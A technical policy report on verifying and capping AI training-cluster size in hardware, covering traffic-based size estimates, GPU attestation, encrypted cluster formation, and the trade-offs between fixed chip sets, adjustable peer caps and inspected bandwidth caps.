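Start-up time is another possible clue to a job's size, because each process exchanges information with all the others. Standard NCCL takes tens of seconds to start jobs of fewer than 1,000 GPUs and more than four minutes for 96,000. Meta's version is up to 11 times faster at 96,000 GPUs, so a job of that size could start about as quickly as one a hundredth of its size using standard NCCL.

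### Reconstructing the layout from many chips

Someone who can compare traffic across many chips can learn much more from it. Liu and colleagues built their system for Alibaba's cloud, which trains models for many customers. The company wanted to test the network paths that each job used, but it couldn't see the customers' models or how the customers had split them. It could measure the traffic at every NIC once per second.

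The method relies on chips in the same position in different replicas doing the same work at the same time. The system converts each NIC's traffic into a pattern of frequencies, which describes how often bursts occur, and then groups NICs with similar patterns. The groups should be about equal in size, the total number of GPUs should divide evenly by that size, and no group should contain two NICs from one server.

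In the 512-GPU example, this should produce 64 groups of eight. The size of a group equals the number of replicas, so there are eight replicas of 64 GPUs each. Small differences in timing show the order of the pipeline stages, because bursts reach the earlier stages first.

Over six months, the system found 4,816 network failures with 98.2% precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) and 99.3% recall (the share of real failures it found). These figures don't directly measure how often it gets a job's layout right. They do provide some indirect evidence that the layouts are good, because the system used them to cut the number of paths it tested by more than 95% and still missed few failures. The system is less reliable for customers who are debugging or who use unfamiliar kinds of parallelism.

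This approach doesn't transfer to a single chip. The system starts with the total number of GPUs, which is the number a single-chip method would have to estimate. It also depends on finding many chips with the same traffic pattern. One chip provides only its own pattern, which could look the same whether the chip has eight counterparts or 800.

### The lower bound from a single chip

A chip can learn more about its own replica than about the number of replicas. Pipeline stages have to wait for data at the start and end of each step, and the wait grows with the length of the pipeline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle time to working time as

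(P − 1) / (k × M)

where P is the number of chips in the pipeline, k the number of model slices on each chip and M the number of small batches that pass through in a step. A chip in the middle of the pipeline can count k × M, because it receives activations that many times. If it counted 64 arrivals and was idle for 23% as long as it worked, P would be about 16.

This is only an estimate, because a chip is also idle while it waits for a slow neighbour, and the developer can change the schedule. But traffic can still help estimate a job's size if the job follows a familiar design and nobody is trying to distort the estimate.

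The minimum job size the chip can establish depends on which assumptions are allowed. If the chip can confirm that its 11 peers in the Llama run are separate accelerators doing the same job, the job must contain at least 12 chips, whatever the layout.

The minimum rises if the rule also assumes a regular grid and the chip can work out which peers belong to which kind of group. Eight chips share a tensor group, two different pipeline neighbours mean at least three stages, and two different neighbours in the gradient ring mean at least three replicas, so the job has at least 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 chips. Using the idle-time estimate of 16 stages instead of three would raise the minimum to 384.

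All three figures are far below 16,384. A chip that enforced a limit of 1,000 would have allowed the Llama run, even under the most generous assumptions. An operator could also defeat the estimate by changing the layout or timing so that the assumptions failed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly expect that a chip's activity will be difficult to identify from outside measurements such as power use when a well-resourced state is trying to hide it. They consider limits on bandwidth between groups of chips more promising.

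Enforcing a cap on cluster size requires an upper bound on that size, and one chip's traffic doesn't provide one. Even if a chip has only a few peers, each of them may be connected to other chips. To rule out a larger job, the chip would need trustworthy information from its peers about their own connections, or a physical limit on the traffic that can pass beyond them.

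## Identifying peers by cryptographic handshake

A chip must confirm which device a peer is before it can rely on what the peer reports about its connections. Link readings are little help, because the host's software supplies the device names in them. In a cryptographic handshake, the two chips exchange messages that only a device with a particular secret key could have produced, so the host can't forge the messages it carries. Nvidia's recent chips contain such keys, and the company publishes a program that uses them to check how eight GPUs and four switches connect.

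### Device keys, certificates and attestation

A chip signs messages with its private device key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but can't create them. Nvidia fuses a private key into each GPU at the factory and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. An operator who can change a GPU's PCI address therefore still can't change its key.

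A public key doesn't show who made the chip, so Nvidia signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to one of its products. Certificates form a chain in which each key signs the certificate for the next, starting from a key the verifier already trusts. A chip that stores this first key can verify any number of other chips.

Attestation is a signed report by a device about its identity and state, which another party, the verifier, can check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a form in which the hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded at start-up. The measurement is a hash, a short code that changes with any change to the software, and the verifier compares it with a reference value from the manufacturer. The verifier also sends a random number, called a nonce, for the device to include in its report, so that nobody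 can pass off an old report as a new one.

The firmware measurement matters as much as the identity, because a rule in firmware restrains a peer only if the peer runs that firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that Nvidia's GPUs start only with firmware that the company has signed. An attestation report also shows which version is running.

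### What a handshake adds to a link reading

When chip A finds an active link, it sends a nonce through the link, and chip B returns a signed report and its certificates. A checks the certificates, the signature, the nonce and the firmware version, and B then verifies A in the same way. If two links lead to the same peer, A receives the same identity over both, so it can count distinct peers and not just links.

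The signature proves that B received the question and answered it, but not that B is at the far end of the cable, because a device in between could have passed the messages along.

Encryption largely solves this problem. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, two devices agree on a secret key by sending each other numbers that don't reveal it. If each device signs its part of the exchange, only those two have the key. A device in between can forward or block the encrypted data, but it can't read the data, and any change would be detected. The handshake therefore identifies the device that can use the data, which matters more for a training job than the identity of the device on the cable.

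Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a cryptographic handshake between a GPU and its driver on the CPU. Enforcing a cluster-size rule would require this kind of handshake between accelerators, with the chips themselves doing the checking.

### Nvidia's check of eight GPUs and four switches

The closest existing product is a check in Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode for servers with eight Hopper-generation GPUs, such as the H100. Nvidia designed this mode for customers who rent a server and don't want its operator to read their data. The customer works in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host can't read. All eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches are assigned to this virtual machine.

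A verifier program then takes the following steps, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*:

1. It counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is in the right mode.
2. It collects a signed report from every GPU and checks the reports.
3. If the GPUs pass, it collects and checks reports from the switches.
4. If the switches pass, it compares the connections between the devices with the expected topology.
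5. It sets the GPUs to a "ready" state, in which they accept work.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run. The program finds eight GPUs and four switches, then generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches. Its built-in policies, which the user can't configure, set the conditions for passing.

For the topology comparison, the reports contain identifiers from both ends of the connections. A GPU's report can list the switches it connects to, in a field that NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has two matching fields, one for the switch's own identifier and one for the GPUs it connects to. All three fields are optional, and the documentation doesn't spell out the comparison rule, but the fields allow an obvious one. In a correctly wired server:

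- every GPU lists the same four switches;
- those four identifiers match the ones the switches give for themselves;
- every switch lists the same eight GPUs.

Each of the 8 × 4 = 32 GPU-switch pairs appears in the reports from both ends. The switches' reports are more useful for estimating size because a GPU's links end at the switches. If a switch also connected to a ninth GPU, the other GPUs' reports would look the same, but the switch's report would list an extra identifier. The switches' reports therefore give an exact count of the GPUs on the NVLink network, signed by devices that can detect the connections directly.

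The check assumes, however, that the person running it wants a true answer. The verifier runs in the customer's own virtual machine and can accept evidence from a file that the customer provides. Users can also set the ready state manually (NVIDIA, 2025). This is reasonable for privacy, since customers have no reason to deceive themselves about who can read their data. Under a cluster-size rule, however, the customer may want to exceed the limit, so the chip itself would have to run the check and refuse to work if the check failed.

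The check can run locally or through Nvidia's remote service, but even the local version relies on some outside information. The list of GPU claims includes whether the verifier could fetch reference measurements from a server and whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. A chip with no outside contact would have to store the reference measurements in advance, and it couldn't check whether Nvidia had revoked a stolen key.

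### Other servers and unencrypted NVLink

The H100 check covers one server. It compares the topology of the GPUs and NVSwitches but not the NICs, which connect the server to the rest of the cluster, so a job on 16,384 GPUs could run on 2,048 servers that each passed. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a NIC can't read directly from a GPU's memory in this mode, so data for another server has to go through the CPU's memory first. This makes transfers between servers slower but still possible.

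The mode also sends data over NVLink without encryption. On Hopper, encrypted NVLink traffic would have to pass through the copy engine, the part of a GPU that moves blocks of data. Nvidia's *Introduction* says this adds delay and can reduce performance. Nvidia instead chose to treat the NVLink network as trusted. A reply in the company's developer forum, under *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, acknowledges that a physical attack could expose this data. It says an attacker would probably need specialised equipment and changes to the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

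A size rule that relies on attestation typically checks which devices are present only once, at start-up. Because the later traffic is not encrypted, nothing ties it to those devices. The operator also owns the circuit boards, so it has far more opportunity to modify them than an intruder in someone else's datacenter.

### Encrypted links on Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink at close to full speed. Nvidia supports this for up to eight GPUs in B200 and B300 servers. The feature arrived some time after Nvidia announced it, but a customer in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* reports that it works on eight B200s.

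In Hopper's mode, the switches handle readable data, so the customer has to trust them and the verifier has to attest them. On Blackwell, they forward encrypted data, so they don't need the same trust.

But the host still controls the switches. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested B300 servers in which the host divides the GPUs among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets the routes between the GPUs. Customers can check their own GPUs, but they can't obtain signed evidence of which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator configured it or which routes it loaded into the switches.

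This would be a serious problem for a rule that relied on a map of the network, but less of one for a rule that relies on keys. If a chip encrypts its data for particular peers, other recipients can't read it, even if a switch redirects it to them.

Nvidia's Rubin generation extends the protected group from a server to a rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including NVLink. Attesting so many devices as a single system is still fairly new, and the CC Summit (2026) programme includes an Nvidia talk on the challenge of doing this for dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches.

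The scale-out network is the larger gap, since a job grows beyond one rack mainly by using that network. Some of the components needed to close this gap exist. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists attestation for the newest NVLink switch and for three generations of the company's ConnectX NICs. An attested NIC can prove which firmware it runs, which would make its list of open connections more believable if the firmware reported that list to the accelerator. NVIDIA does not describe firmware that does this.

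### Encrypted cluster formation

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a handshake that would cover a whole cluster. In this design, each accelerator has a "guarantee processor", a small secure processor that checks whether the accelerator's use follows certain rules. In one version, it sits on the only path for data into and out of the accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Nobody has built the full system.

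Their protocol, which they call encrypted cluster formation, has seven steps:

1. Someone declares a graph of the cluster, which lists every device by its identifier and shows which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and makes a list of the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from an outside governance system that approves the connections or from a local table.
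4. It generates a random session key and loads this key into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved device's public key and sends the results to those devices.
6. Each guarantee processor decrypts the session keys it has received and can also check that it has approval to communicate with their senders.
7. It loads the approved session keys into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

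Public-key encryption lets devices with no shared secret communicate safely, but it is slow, so the protocol uses it only to deliver the session keys. The protocol then encrypts the training data with AES-GCM, a much faster method in which both sides use the same key. AES-GCM also adds a tag to each message so the receiver can detect changes.

The setup work depends on how many peers each chip has. In the Llama layout with 11 peers per chip, each chip would encrypt its session key at most 11 times, for a total of about 180,000 encryptions across 16,384 chips. If 100,000 chips all had to communicate directly with one another, the total would be about 10 billion.

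Each chip uses the same session key for every peer it sends data to. This suits AI training, where a chip often sends the same data to several peers. But an attacker who extracts the keys from one chip can read everything sent with those keys by the chips that send it data, including data meant for other chips, and can forge messages from those senders. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender could occasionally sign a summary of its recent messages with its private key, which would expose forgeries but wouldn't stop the attacker from reading the data.

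### Outside approval or a local table of keys

The two options in step 3 produce quite different systems of governance.

| | Outside approval | Local table |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the peers' public keys | A governance system | A table available to the chip without outside contact |
| Contact when forming a cluster | Required | None |
| Who receives the cluster's layout | The governance system | Only the operator and its chips |
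| Possible conditions | Can include new limits on bandwidth or time | Only rules already on the chip |
| Response to a newly stolen key | The system can refuse it | The key works until someone updates the table |

Outside approval is the stronger option for a regulator. The governance system receives requests from every chip, so it can compare them and count the devices in the whole cluster. It can also reduce how much public-key cryptography the chips have to do. But each new cluster depends on an outside body that learns the cluster's layout and can refuse permission.

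Only the local table works for a rule that needs no outside contact. Petrie and Aarne expect the accelerator's manufacturer to supply it, and note that Nvidia already supports device checks on systems with no network connection. For an international agreement, they suggest that each party monitoring the manufacturing process publish its own table, so that others can compare the tables for inconsistencies.

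A table of ten million accelerators would take up a gigabyte at 100 bytes per device. Certificates would avoid this storage, because each peer could present its own and the chip would need to store only the manufacturer's root key. With either method, a chip that never receives updates can't reject a key that someone steals later. A table also can't include chips made after its last update.

### The cost of encryption

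Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computation the encryption would take as a share of what an H100 can do. The formula is

share = (bytes per second × operations per byte) / (operations per second)

AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of roughly four operations to the data, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The tags that detect changes add about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations per second. For NVLink, at 900 gigabytes per second, the result is

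(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) = 3.4%

The table gives the results for three kinds of traffic.

| Traffic to encrypt | Speed (gigabytes per second) | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, including the route to the scale-out network | 128 | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 | 3.4% |
| The chip's own memory | 3,000 | 11.4% |

(The formula that Petrie and Aarne print for PCIe contains the memory speed of 3,000 gigabytes per second by mistake. Their answer of 0.5% is correct for 128, the PCIe speed they give elsewhere.)

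These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and in practice dedicated circuits would do the cryptography. Many NICs already have such circuits and can encrypt up to 800 Gbit/s. For hardware that can't keep up, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking the authenticity of a random sample of messages. That could detect forged data, but it wouldn't prevent an unauthorised chip from reading real data, so it would be a poor substitute for full encryption in a rule that limits cluster size.

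Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured encrypted NVLink on Blackwell and found that it kept about 89% of its normal bandwidth for large transfers. Each exchange took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds. Encryption probably doesn't cause this delay, because Hopper GPUs had a delay of 9 to 13 microseconds in confidential mode without NVLink encryption. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to work that Nvidia's firmware does before each exchange.

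Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two B300s in confidential mode. At that speed, a delay of 10 to 15 microseconds is as long as it takes to send 5 to 8 megabytes. The delay would therefore be trivial for a 12.7-gigabyte exchange of gradients but significant for the many small exchanges in tensor parallelism.

Turning on the full confidential mode slowed training as a whole by 18–32% in Verma and Drean's tests. That figure includes the overhead of encrypting the CPU's memory and the traffic between CPU and GPU. A size rule that required encrypting only the traffic between accelerators could avoid much of this overhead, but nobody has measured such a system.

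### Switches that process data

Encryption also conflicts with switches that do part of the computation. To add up gradients from several GPUs, a switch has to read them, so it needs the keys.

One solution is to leave the keys with the GPUs and give up this feature. According to Verma and Drean, Blackwell's confidential mode does this, so the GPUs go back to adding up gradients among themselves in rings or trees. (Nvidia's release notes also list the software functions for this feature as unsupported in Hopper's confidential mode, even though Hopper's switches can read the data.) Rings and trees need more traffic than a switch that does the adding, but they help with counting because a GPU that can't hand its data to a switch for processing has to exchange it with other GPUs and needs a key for each one.

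Petrie and Aarne's solution is to give the switch its own guarantee processor. The switch would decrypt the incoming data, add it up, encrypt the total and send it on. This restores the performance but makes the switch one of the chip's authenticated peers, possibly the only one on that network. To count the accelerators behind the switch, the chip would need a signed list from it, like those in Nvidia's H100 check.

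### What a count of authenticated peers proves

If a chip completes handshakes with 11 accelerators, that is good evidence that 11 separate, genuine devices can receive its data. The earlier minimum of 12 chips therefore holds for the cluster. It may not hold for a single training job, because a handshake identifies a device and its firmware but not the work the device is doing.

Counting completed handshakes gives only a minimum, even for the chip's direct peers, unless the chip refuses to exchange data with any device that can't complete one. Otherwise, the count would miss older accelerators without device keys. The host processor is a harder case because, although it isn't an accelerator, the chip has to accept work from it and return results, which the host can send anywhere.

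The count also doesn't cover the peers' other connections, so all 16,384 GPUs in the Llama run could have authenticated their peers without any handshake failing. Limiting the number of keys a chip will accept would restrict how many direct peers it has, but each of those peers could still have other peers.

The graph in step 1 of Petrie and Aarne's protocol partly solves this, because it lists every device in the cluster and a guarantee processor could count the entries. But the operator might give different chips different graphs, and with local tables no outside body would compare them. The chips could compare graphs themselves by exchanging a hash of the graph during each handshake and refusing any peer whose hash differs. If A's graph matches B's and B's matches C's, then A and C also have the same graph, even if they never communicate. Every chip in a connected group would then have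 the same graph, and the group could not contain more devices than that graph lists.

Petrie and Aarne don't include this comparison in their protocol. The comparison would work only if the chips' firmware and keys stayed secure, since one compromised chip could join two groups by presenting a different graph to each. It also wouldn't cover data that leaves through the host.

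## Choosing a rule: fixed set, adjustable cap or bandwidth cap

A chip that can authenticate its peers still needs a rule for which ones to accept. The rule could name the chip's partners in advance (a fixed set), limit how many partners it has (an adjustable cap), or let it exchange data with any chip but limit the speed of data leaving its own group (a bandwidth cap). The choice matters mainly after the cluster is up and running, when chips fail, change owners or need to join a larger job.

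### A fixed set of partners

Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at the think tank RAND introduced the fixed set in January 2024, in the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Chips in a fixed set form a pod. They exchange data with each other at full speed but have only a slow connection to anything outside, which makes it hard to combine many pods for one large training job.

The paper's purpose was export control. Its subtitle, given in full in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that could exempt products from US export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The Commerce Department had rewritten 3A090 three months earlier, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and CNAS points out that the same document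 asked for comments on controls of this kind. Ansari says the idea of keeping communication outside an approved pod below 1 gigabyte per second came from that request.

The fixed set therefore began as a deal for manufacturers, who could sell restricted chips to customers barred from buying unrestricted ones. Later proposals use the same incentive. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to promise chip companies future access to export markets if they add certain security features. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would lower the 1,700-chip limit on exports to less trusted countries under an existing licence exception, then let companies send extra chips, up to the old limit, if those chips have a "High Security" certificate.

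To enforce a fixed set, a chip needs a list of its partners' identities and a way to check them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest securing the list with a hardware root of trust, a small protected circuit that holds the chip's keys. The chips would test for changes such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they found any. For a pod of 128 chips at 100 bytes per identity, the list takes up about 13 kilobytes.

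A fixed set also limits the size of the whole cluster, which peer counts didn't reveal in the Llama run, where each GPU had 11 peers in a job of 16,384. Every chip in the pod has the same list, so its peers' peers are on the list too. However the operator arranges the connections, a pod of 128 authenticated chips can't join a larger cluster except over the slow connection to the outside.

Nobody has built such a pod, but Ansari notes that the H100's NVLink already provides the fast communication inside one. Nvidia's check of eight GPUs and four switches covers part of what a fixed set needs. The chips would also have to refuse to work when the check fails, and the check would have to include their NICs.

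### Repairs and resale

Chips in large clusters break often enough to cause serious problems for a fixed set. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta blamed 148 of them on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' memory.

Suppose that each of those 148 faults required a new GPU, and that Meta had built its cluster from 128 fixed sets of 128 chips. Each set would have lost a chip about every 47 days, or roughly eight a year. A set of eight chips would have lost one about every two years, but that one loss would take away an eighth of its capacity. (These rates are only rough. Some faulty GPUs probably worked again after a restart, while some of the memory faults must have required new GPUs, since the memory sits in the same package as the chip.)

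An operator could buy spares that are already on the list. But a working spare is just another chip, so a regulator would have to treat a set of 128 chips with eight spares as a set of 136. Replacing a whole pod because a few of its chips have failed would be very expensive. Otherwise, an authorised body would have to sign a new list replacing the broken chip with a new one.

Issuing new lists could let the set grow. If an operator reports a working chip as broken and gives the new list to only half of the pod, the other half will still accept the old chip. The pod then has 129 members, and more false reports could add others. Chips could prevent this by refusing any peer whose list differs from their own, just as they could compare hashes of a cluster graph. The authority could also ask for the broken chip back. O'Gara and colleagues consider how to replace broken hardware securely an open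 research question, and expect it to be harder for fixed sets than for other designs.

Fixed sets would also make individual chips harder to resell. A chip from one pod would be of little use to a buyer with a different pod, because the two wouldn't connect. Owners would have to sell the whole pod or get a new list for the buyer. This would be less of a burden for machines like Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which customers already buy as a unit.

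### An adjustable cap on peers

O'Gara and colleagues' alternative, the adjustable cap, lets the operator choose and replace a chip's peers freely. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every peer before exchanging data, and refuses new peers once it reaches its cap. Only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can change the cap. The chips periodically check whether it has fallen and, if so, limit or shut down communication with other chips.

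Repairs are much easier under this rule. When a chip fails, each of its peers has a free place, which the replacement can fill without anyone's permission. A chip sold on its own can join the buyer's cluster in the same way.

The proposal leaves some important details open, including the period over which a chip counts its peers. If a chip counted only its current peers, it could exchange data with ten chips in one minute and ten different ones in the next. It could instead keep counting each peer for, say, a day after their last contact, but then the replacement for a broken chip might have to wait a day to connect.

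O'Gara and colleagues describe the adjustable cap in one passage as a limit on the total number of interconnected chips, and in another as a limit on how many chips each chip can communicate with. A cap of 11 peers per chip would have allowed the whole Llama run, while a cap on the total would have stopped it. To enforce a cap on the total, however, each chip would need a trustworthy list of the whole group. The rule would then amount to a fixed set whose members the operator chooses, up to a maximum number.

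Raising the cap is easier than lowering it. To raise it, the authorised body signs a message with the chip's identity and the new number, which the operator has an incentive to deliver. The operator has no reason to deliver a message that lowers the cap, so a chip that communicates only with its operator would keep its higher cap indefinitely.

The solution is to make increases in the cap temporary. A chip could leave the factory with a low permanent cap and accept signed permissions for a higher one, each with an expiry date. Large clusters would then depend on an authority to keep renewing their permissions, much like with CNAS's operating licences, but small clusters would never need outside contact. The chip would need a reliable clock and would have to store the version number of the last permission it accepted, so that the operator couldn't reuse an old one.

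When a permission ran out, the chip would return to its low cap and keep working. This is milder than switching the chip off, which *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* criticises as too drastic because it would also disrupt other work on the same system.

Several governments can share the power to change the cap. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed system, the chip's guarantee processor accepts a new rule only if enough members of a named group have approved it, and different kinds of change can require different approvals. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the idea, presents such hardware as a tool for international governance. For example, two rival countries could agree that raising a cap requires both their signatures.

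This flexibility makes the adjustable cap easier to attack than a permanent limit, because an attacker who can forge or steal a signature can raise it. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open question whether a cap that an authority can change remotely would withstand even moderately well-resourced attackers. Resale is also a problem, because if a trusted laboratory gets a higher cap and then sells its chips, the buyer gets that cap too, at least until the permission expires. CNAS therefore says that on-chip rules need a way to track who owns datacenter AI chips.

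### Bandwidth caps and inspected pods

A low enough bandwidth cap would make it very slow to train a language model across several pods but still let each pod run a finished one. Pods that train a model together have to exchange huge lists of gradients, while a pod that runs a finished model receives and returns only text.

A chip can easily count bytes, but to enforce a bandwidth cap it also has to determine which bytes are leaving the pod. This requires a list of the pod's members, so the cap has to come with something like a fixed set. RAND's proposal combines the two.

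The limit also applies to the pod as a whole, while each chip measures only its own traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an illustration, about 1 Mbit/s for a pod of 128 chips. Divided equally, that gives each chip less than 8 kbit/s. Chips whose needs vary over time would have to share an allowance and trust one another's measurements.

Scher and Thiergart avoid these difficulties by putting the limit in the networking equipment. Special equipment at the edge of each pod would have a physical switch between normal speed, such as 400 Gbit/s, and the very low limit. Inspectors would visit at random, and security cameras would show the switch's position and any changes to the cables. Someone would also have to monitor the supply of cables and equipment to make sure none of it was faster than it appeared. The pod might even need a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, because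 a covert radio link could carry enough data to matter.

The low limit would make loading a large model into memory very slow, so Scher and Thiergart would occasionally allow the fast position, for instance once every 48 hours. Images and video are harder to accommodate because they contain far more data than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods could handle only text, while the others operate under closer oversight.

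This arrangement requires nothing from the chips, so it works with existing ones from any manufacturer. A technician can replace a broken chip in front of the cameras without a new list or signature, as long as the number of chips in the pod stays the same. Scher and Thiergart rate the arrangement as highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than two years. Plugging and unplugging ordinary cables would work in the meantime, though they don't recommend it long term. Ansari likewise classes limits in external infrastructure as "near-term", well ahead of limits in the chip.

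In exchange, inspectors need access to every building, and the rule lasts only as long as the operator cooperates. An operator who turned the switch would have a full-speed cluster immediately. The cameras would reveal the violation but wouldn't prevent it. Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this reversibility, because countries may be more willing to sign an agreement they can easily leave, and governments could lift the limits if large training runs became safe. They add that an agreement meant to last for decades would need something more permanent.

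### Where to put the rule

A rule can run in the accelerator's circuits, its firmware, a NIC, a switch or the software that manages the cluster. Rules that are hardest for an operator to alter tend to take the longest to build.

New circuits inside the accelerator offer the best security, because an attacker would find it very difficult to change signals that never leave the chip. But they can't help with chips that already exist. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the circuits to all leading designs. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to become too weak for frontier training, so the total is

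(1 to 4) + (2.7 to 3.9) = 3.7 to 7.9 years

Work that began in December 2026 would take full effect between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The second part of the estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent rate. If growth slows, older chips will matter for longer. Ansari reports a similar range from another source, 18 months to four years for development and about four more years for widespread use.

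Firmware is much faster to change. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) examines a related rule, under which chips stop working unless they have an unused licence from a regulator. It finds that existing chips could support this within a year if they have three fairly common features: a check that the manufacturer signed the firmware, protection against reverting to older firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for management and security, which Petrie and Aarne see as promising places to run such rules.

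Firmware has two weaknesses. A physical attack can defeat the signature check on some chips, although the equipment might be expensive and the attack hard to repeat across thousands of chips. An operator who already owns the chips can also decline the update. Chips with the new firmware could reject connections from chips without it, which would pressure operators who buy new chips to update their old ones, but a cluster of only old chips would be unaffected.

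Petrie and Aarne are especially interested in the NIC because it carries the traffic between servers, it often has its own programmable processor, and a company other than the accelerator's manufacturer can make it. Amazon already uses its own NICs as security barriers in its cloud, and installs them in its 72-GPU Nvidia racks.

Their strongest design, the "interlock", puts the guarantee processor on the accelerator's only data path, so the processor can enforce a rule without relying on the accelerator's own reports. A modified NIC could serve as the interlock, but NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the NIC, so a NIC attached to one GPU can't count the GPUs in the same rack that it communicates with over NVLink.

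One option is to draw the boundary around the whole rack. Petrie and Aarne note that a tamper-resistant enclosure could surround anything from a single chip to a rack or more. If the NICs were the only way out of a sealed rack, they could control all the data leaving it, and the rack would be the fixed set. Either technicians would then have to open the enclosure to replace broken chips, or the rack would have to keep working without them. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance a chip would lose if all its data went through a guarantee processor, and that relying on one processor creates a single point of failure.

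Switches can observe the traffic of every device plugged into them, including old accelerators with no keys of their own. But a switch's operator can replace it or run a cable around it, so Scher and Thiergart's version needs inspectors.

Management software gives the best counts and is available now. However, Petrie and Aarne explain that although a protected environment on the host processor can produce good evidence of which software ran, it can't stop the operator from running other software that lacks the rule.

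| Where the rule runs | What it can observe | How soon | What an operator would have to do to escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New circuits in the accelerator | All traffic on the chip's own links and the identity of each authenticated peer | 3.7 to 7.9 years for full effect | Physically attack the chips |
| Accelerator firmware | The same, as far as the existing circuits allow | About a year for a similar licensing rule | Decline the update, or physically attack the chips |
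| Modified NIC | Traffic between servers and its destinations, but not NVLink | Perhaps two years of development, then fitting to existing servers | Remove or bypass the NIC, unless an enclosure protects it |
| Full interlock in an enclosure | Everything that enters or leaves the enclosure | No working system yet | Break the enclosure without setting off its defences |
| Network switch | Traffic and devices on its own ports | Less than two years, with inspectors | Replace the switch or change the cables |
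| Management software | The whole cluster and the size of each job | Now | Change the software |

The two-year figure for the NIC comes from Scher and Thiergart, who expect that at least one version of a guarantee processor could be designed and tested in that time. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks difficult. They also guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% under ordinary conditions, about 5% if regulation required it, and perhaps 20% if political leaders were strongly committed.

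### Mixed suppliers and scientific users

Some datacenters use accelerators, NICs and switches from several companies. For a cap to work there, an Nvidia chip would have to recognise an AMD chip's certificate and count that chip as a peer. If it rejected chips from other makers, the rule would give every manufacturer a way to lock in its customers. If it exchanged data with them without counting them, the cap would no longer limit the cluster's total size. A common certificate standard could solve this, but O'Gara and colleagues list securely identifying different kinds of device as an unsolved problem.

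NICs and networking equipment have an advantage here because the same product can work with accelerators from different companies. The disadvantage is that they also serve customers who have nothing to do with AI.

Supercomputers for climate simulation or molecular dynamics use many of the same chips as AI training and also need fast links between thousands of them. A limit on peers or bandwidth would affect this work as much as AI training, because the chip applies the rule whatever it is computing. Ansari finds no published analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate scientific computing.

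An adjustable cap handles scientific users best, since a regulator can grant a weather centre a higher cap. But the higher cap applies to anything the centre runs, so a regulator that wanted to make sure the centre didn't train a large AI model would need another form of checking. A fixed set would require the centre to buy a large pod from the start. With Scher and Thiergart's equipment, inspectors could leave the centre's pods at full speed, but they would then need another way to check what those pods were doing.

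### What each rule reveals about the user

All of these rules reveal less than a regulator could learn by reading a developer's code or data, but they differ in how often they reveal anything and to whom.

| Rule | During normal use | When the owner repairs or enlarges the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Nothing leaves the pod, though the manufacturer has a record of its original members | Whoever signs the new list learns which chip failed and when |
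| Adjustable cap, without expiry | Nothing | Repairs reveal nothing, but a request for a higher cap reveals the owner's plans to the regulator |
| Adjustable cap, with expiry | Each renewal shows the regulator that the owner still wants a large cluster | The same as above |
| Inspected pods | Inspectors see the building, the number of chips and the position of each switch | Cameras record the work |

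With an adjustable cap, a request for an increase could reveal sensitive information about the owner's plans. O'Gara and colleagues envisage a cap that depends on what each owner is authorised to do, so the owner would have to tell the regulator something about its activities. A company that asked to go from 1,000 chips to 20,000 would reveal that it was preparing a large project, perhaps months before its competitors would otherwise find out.

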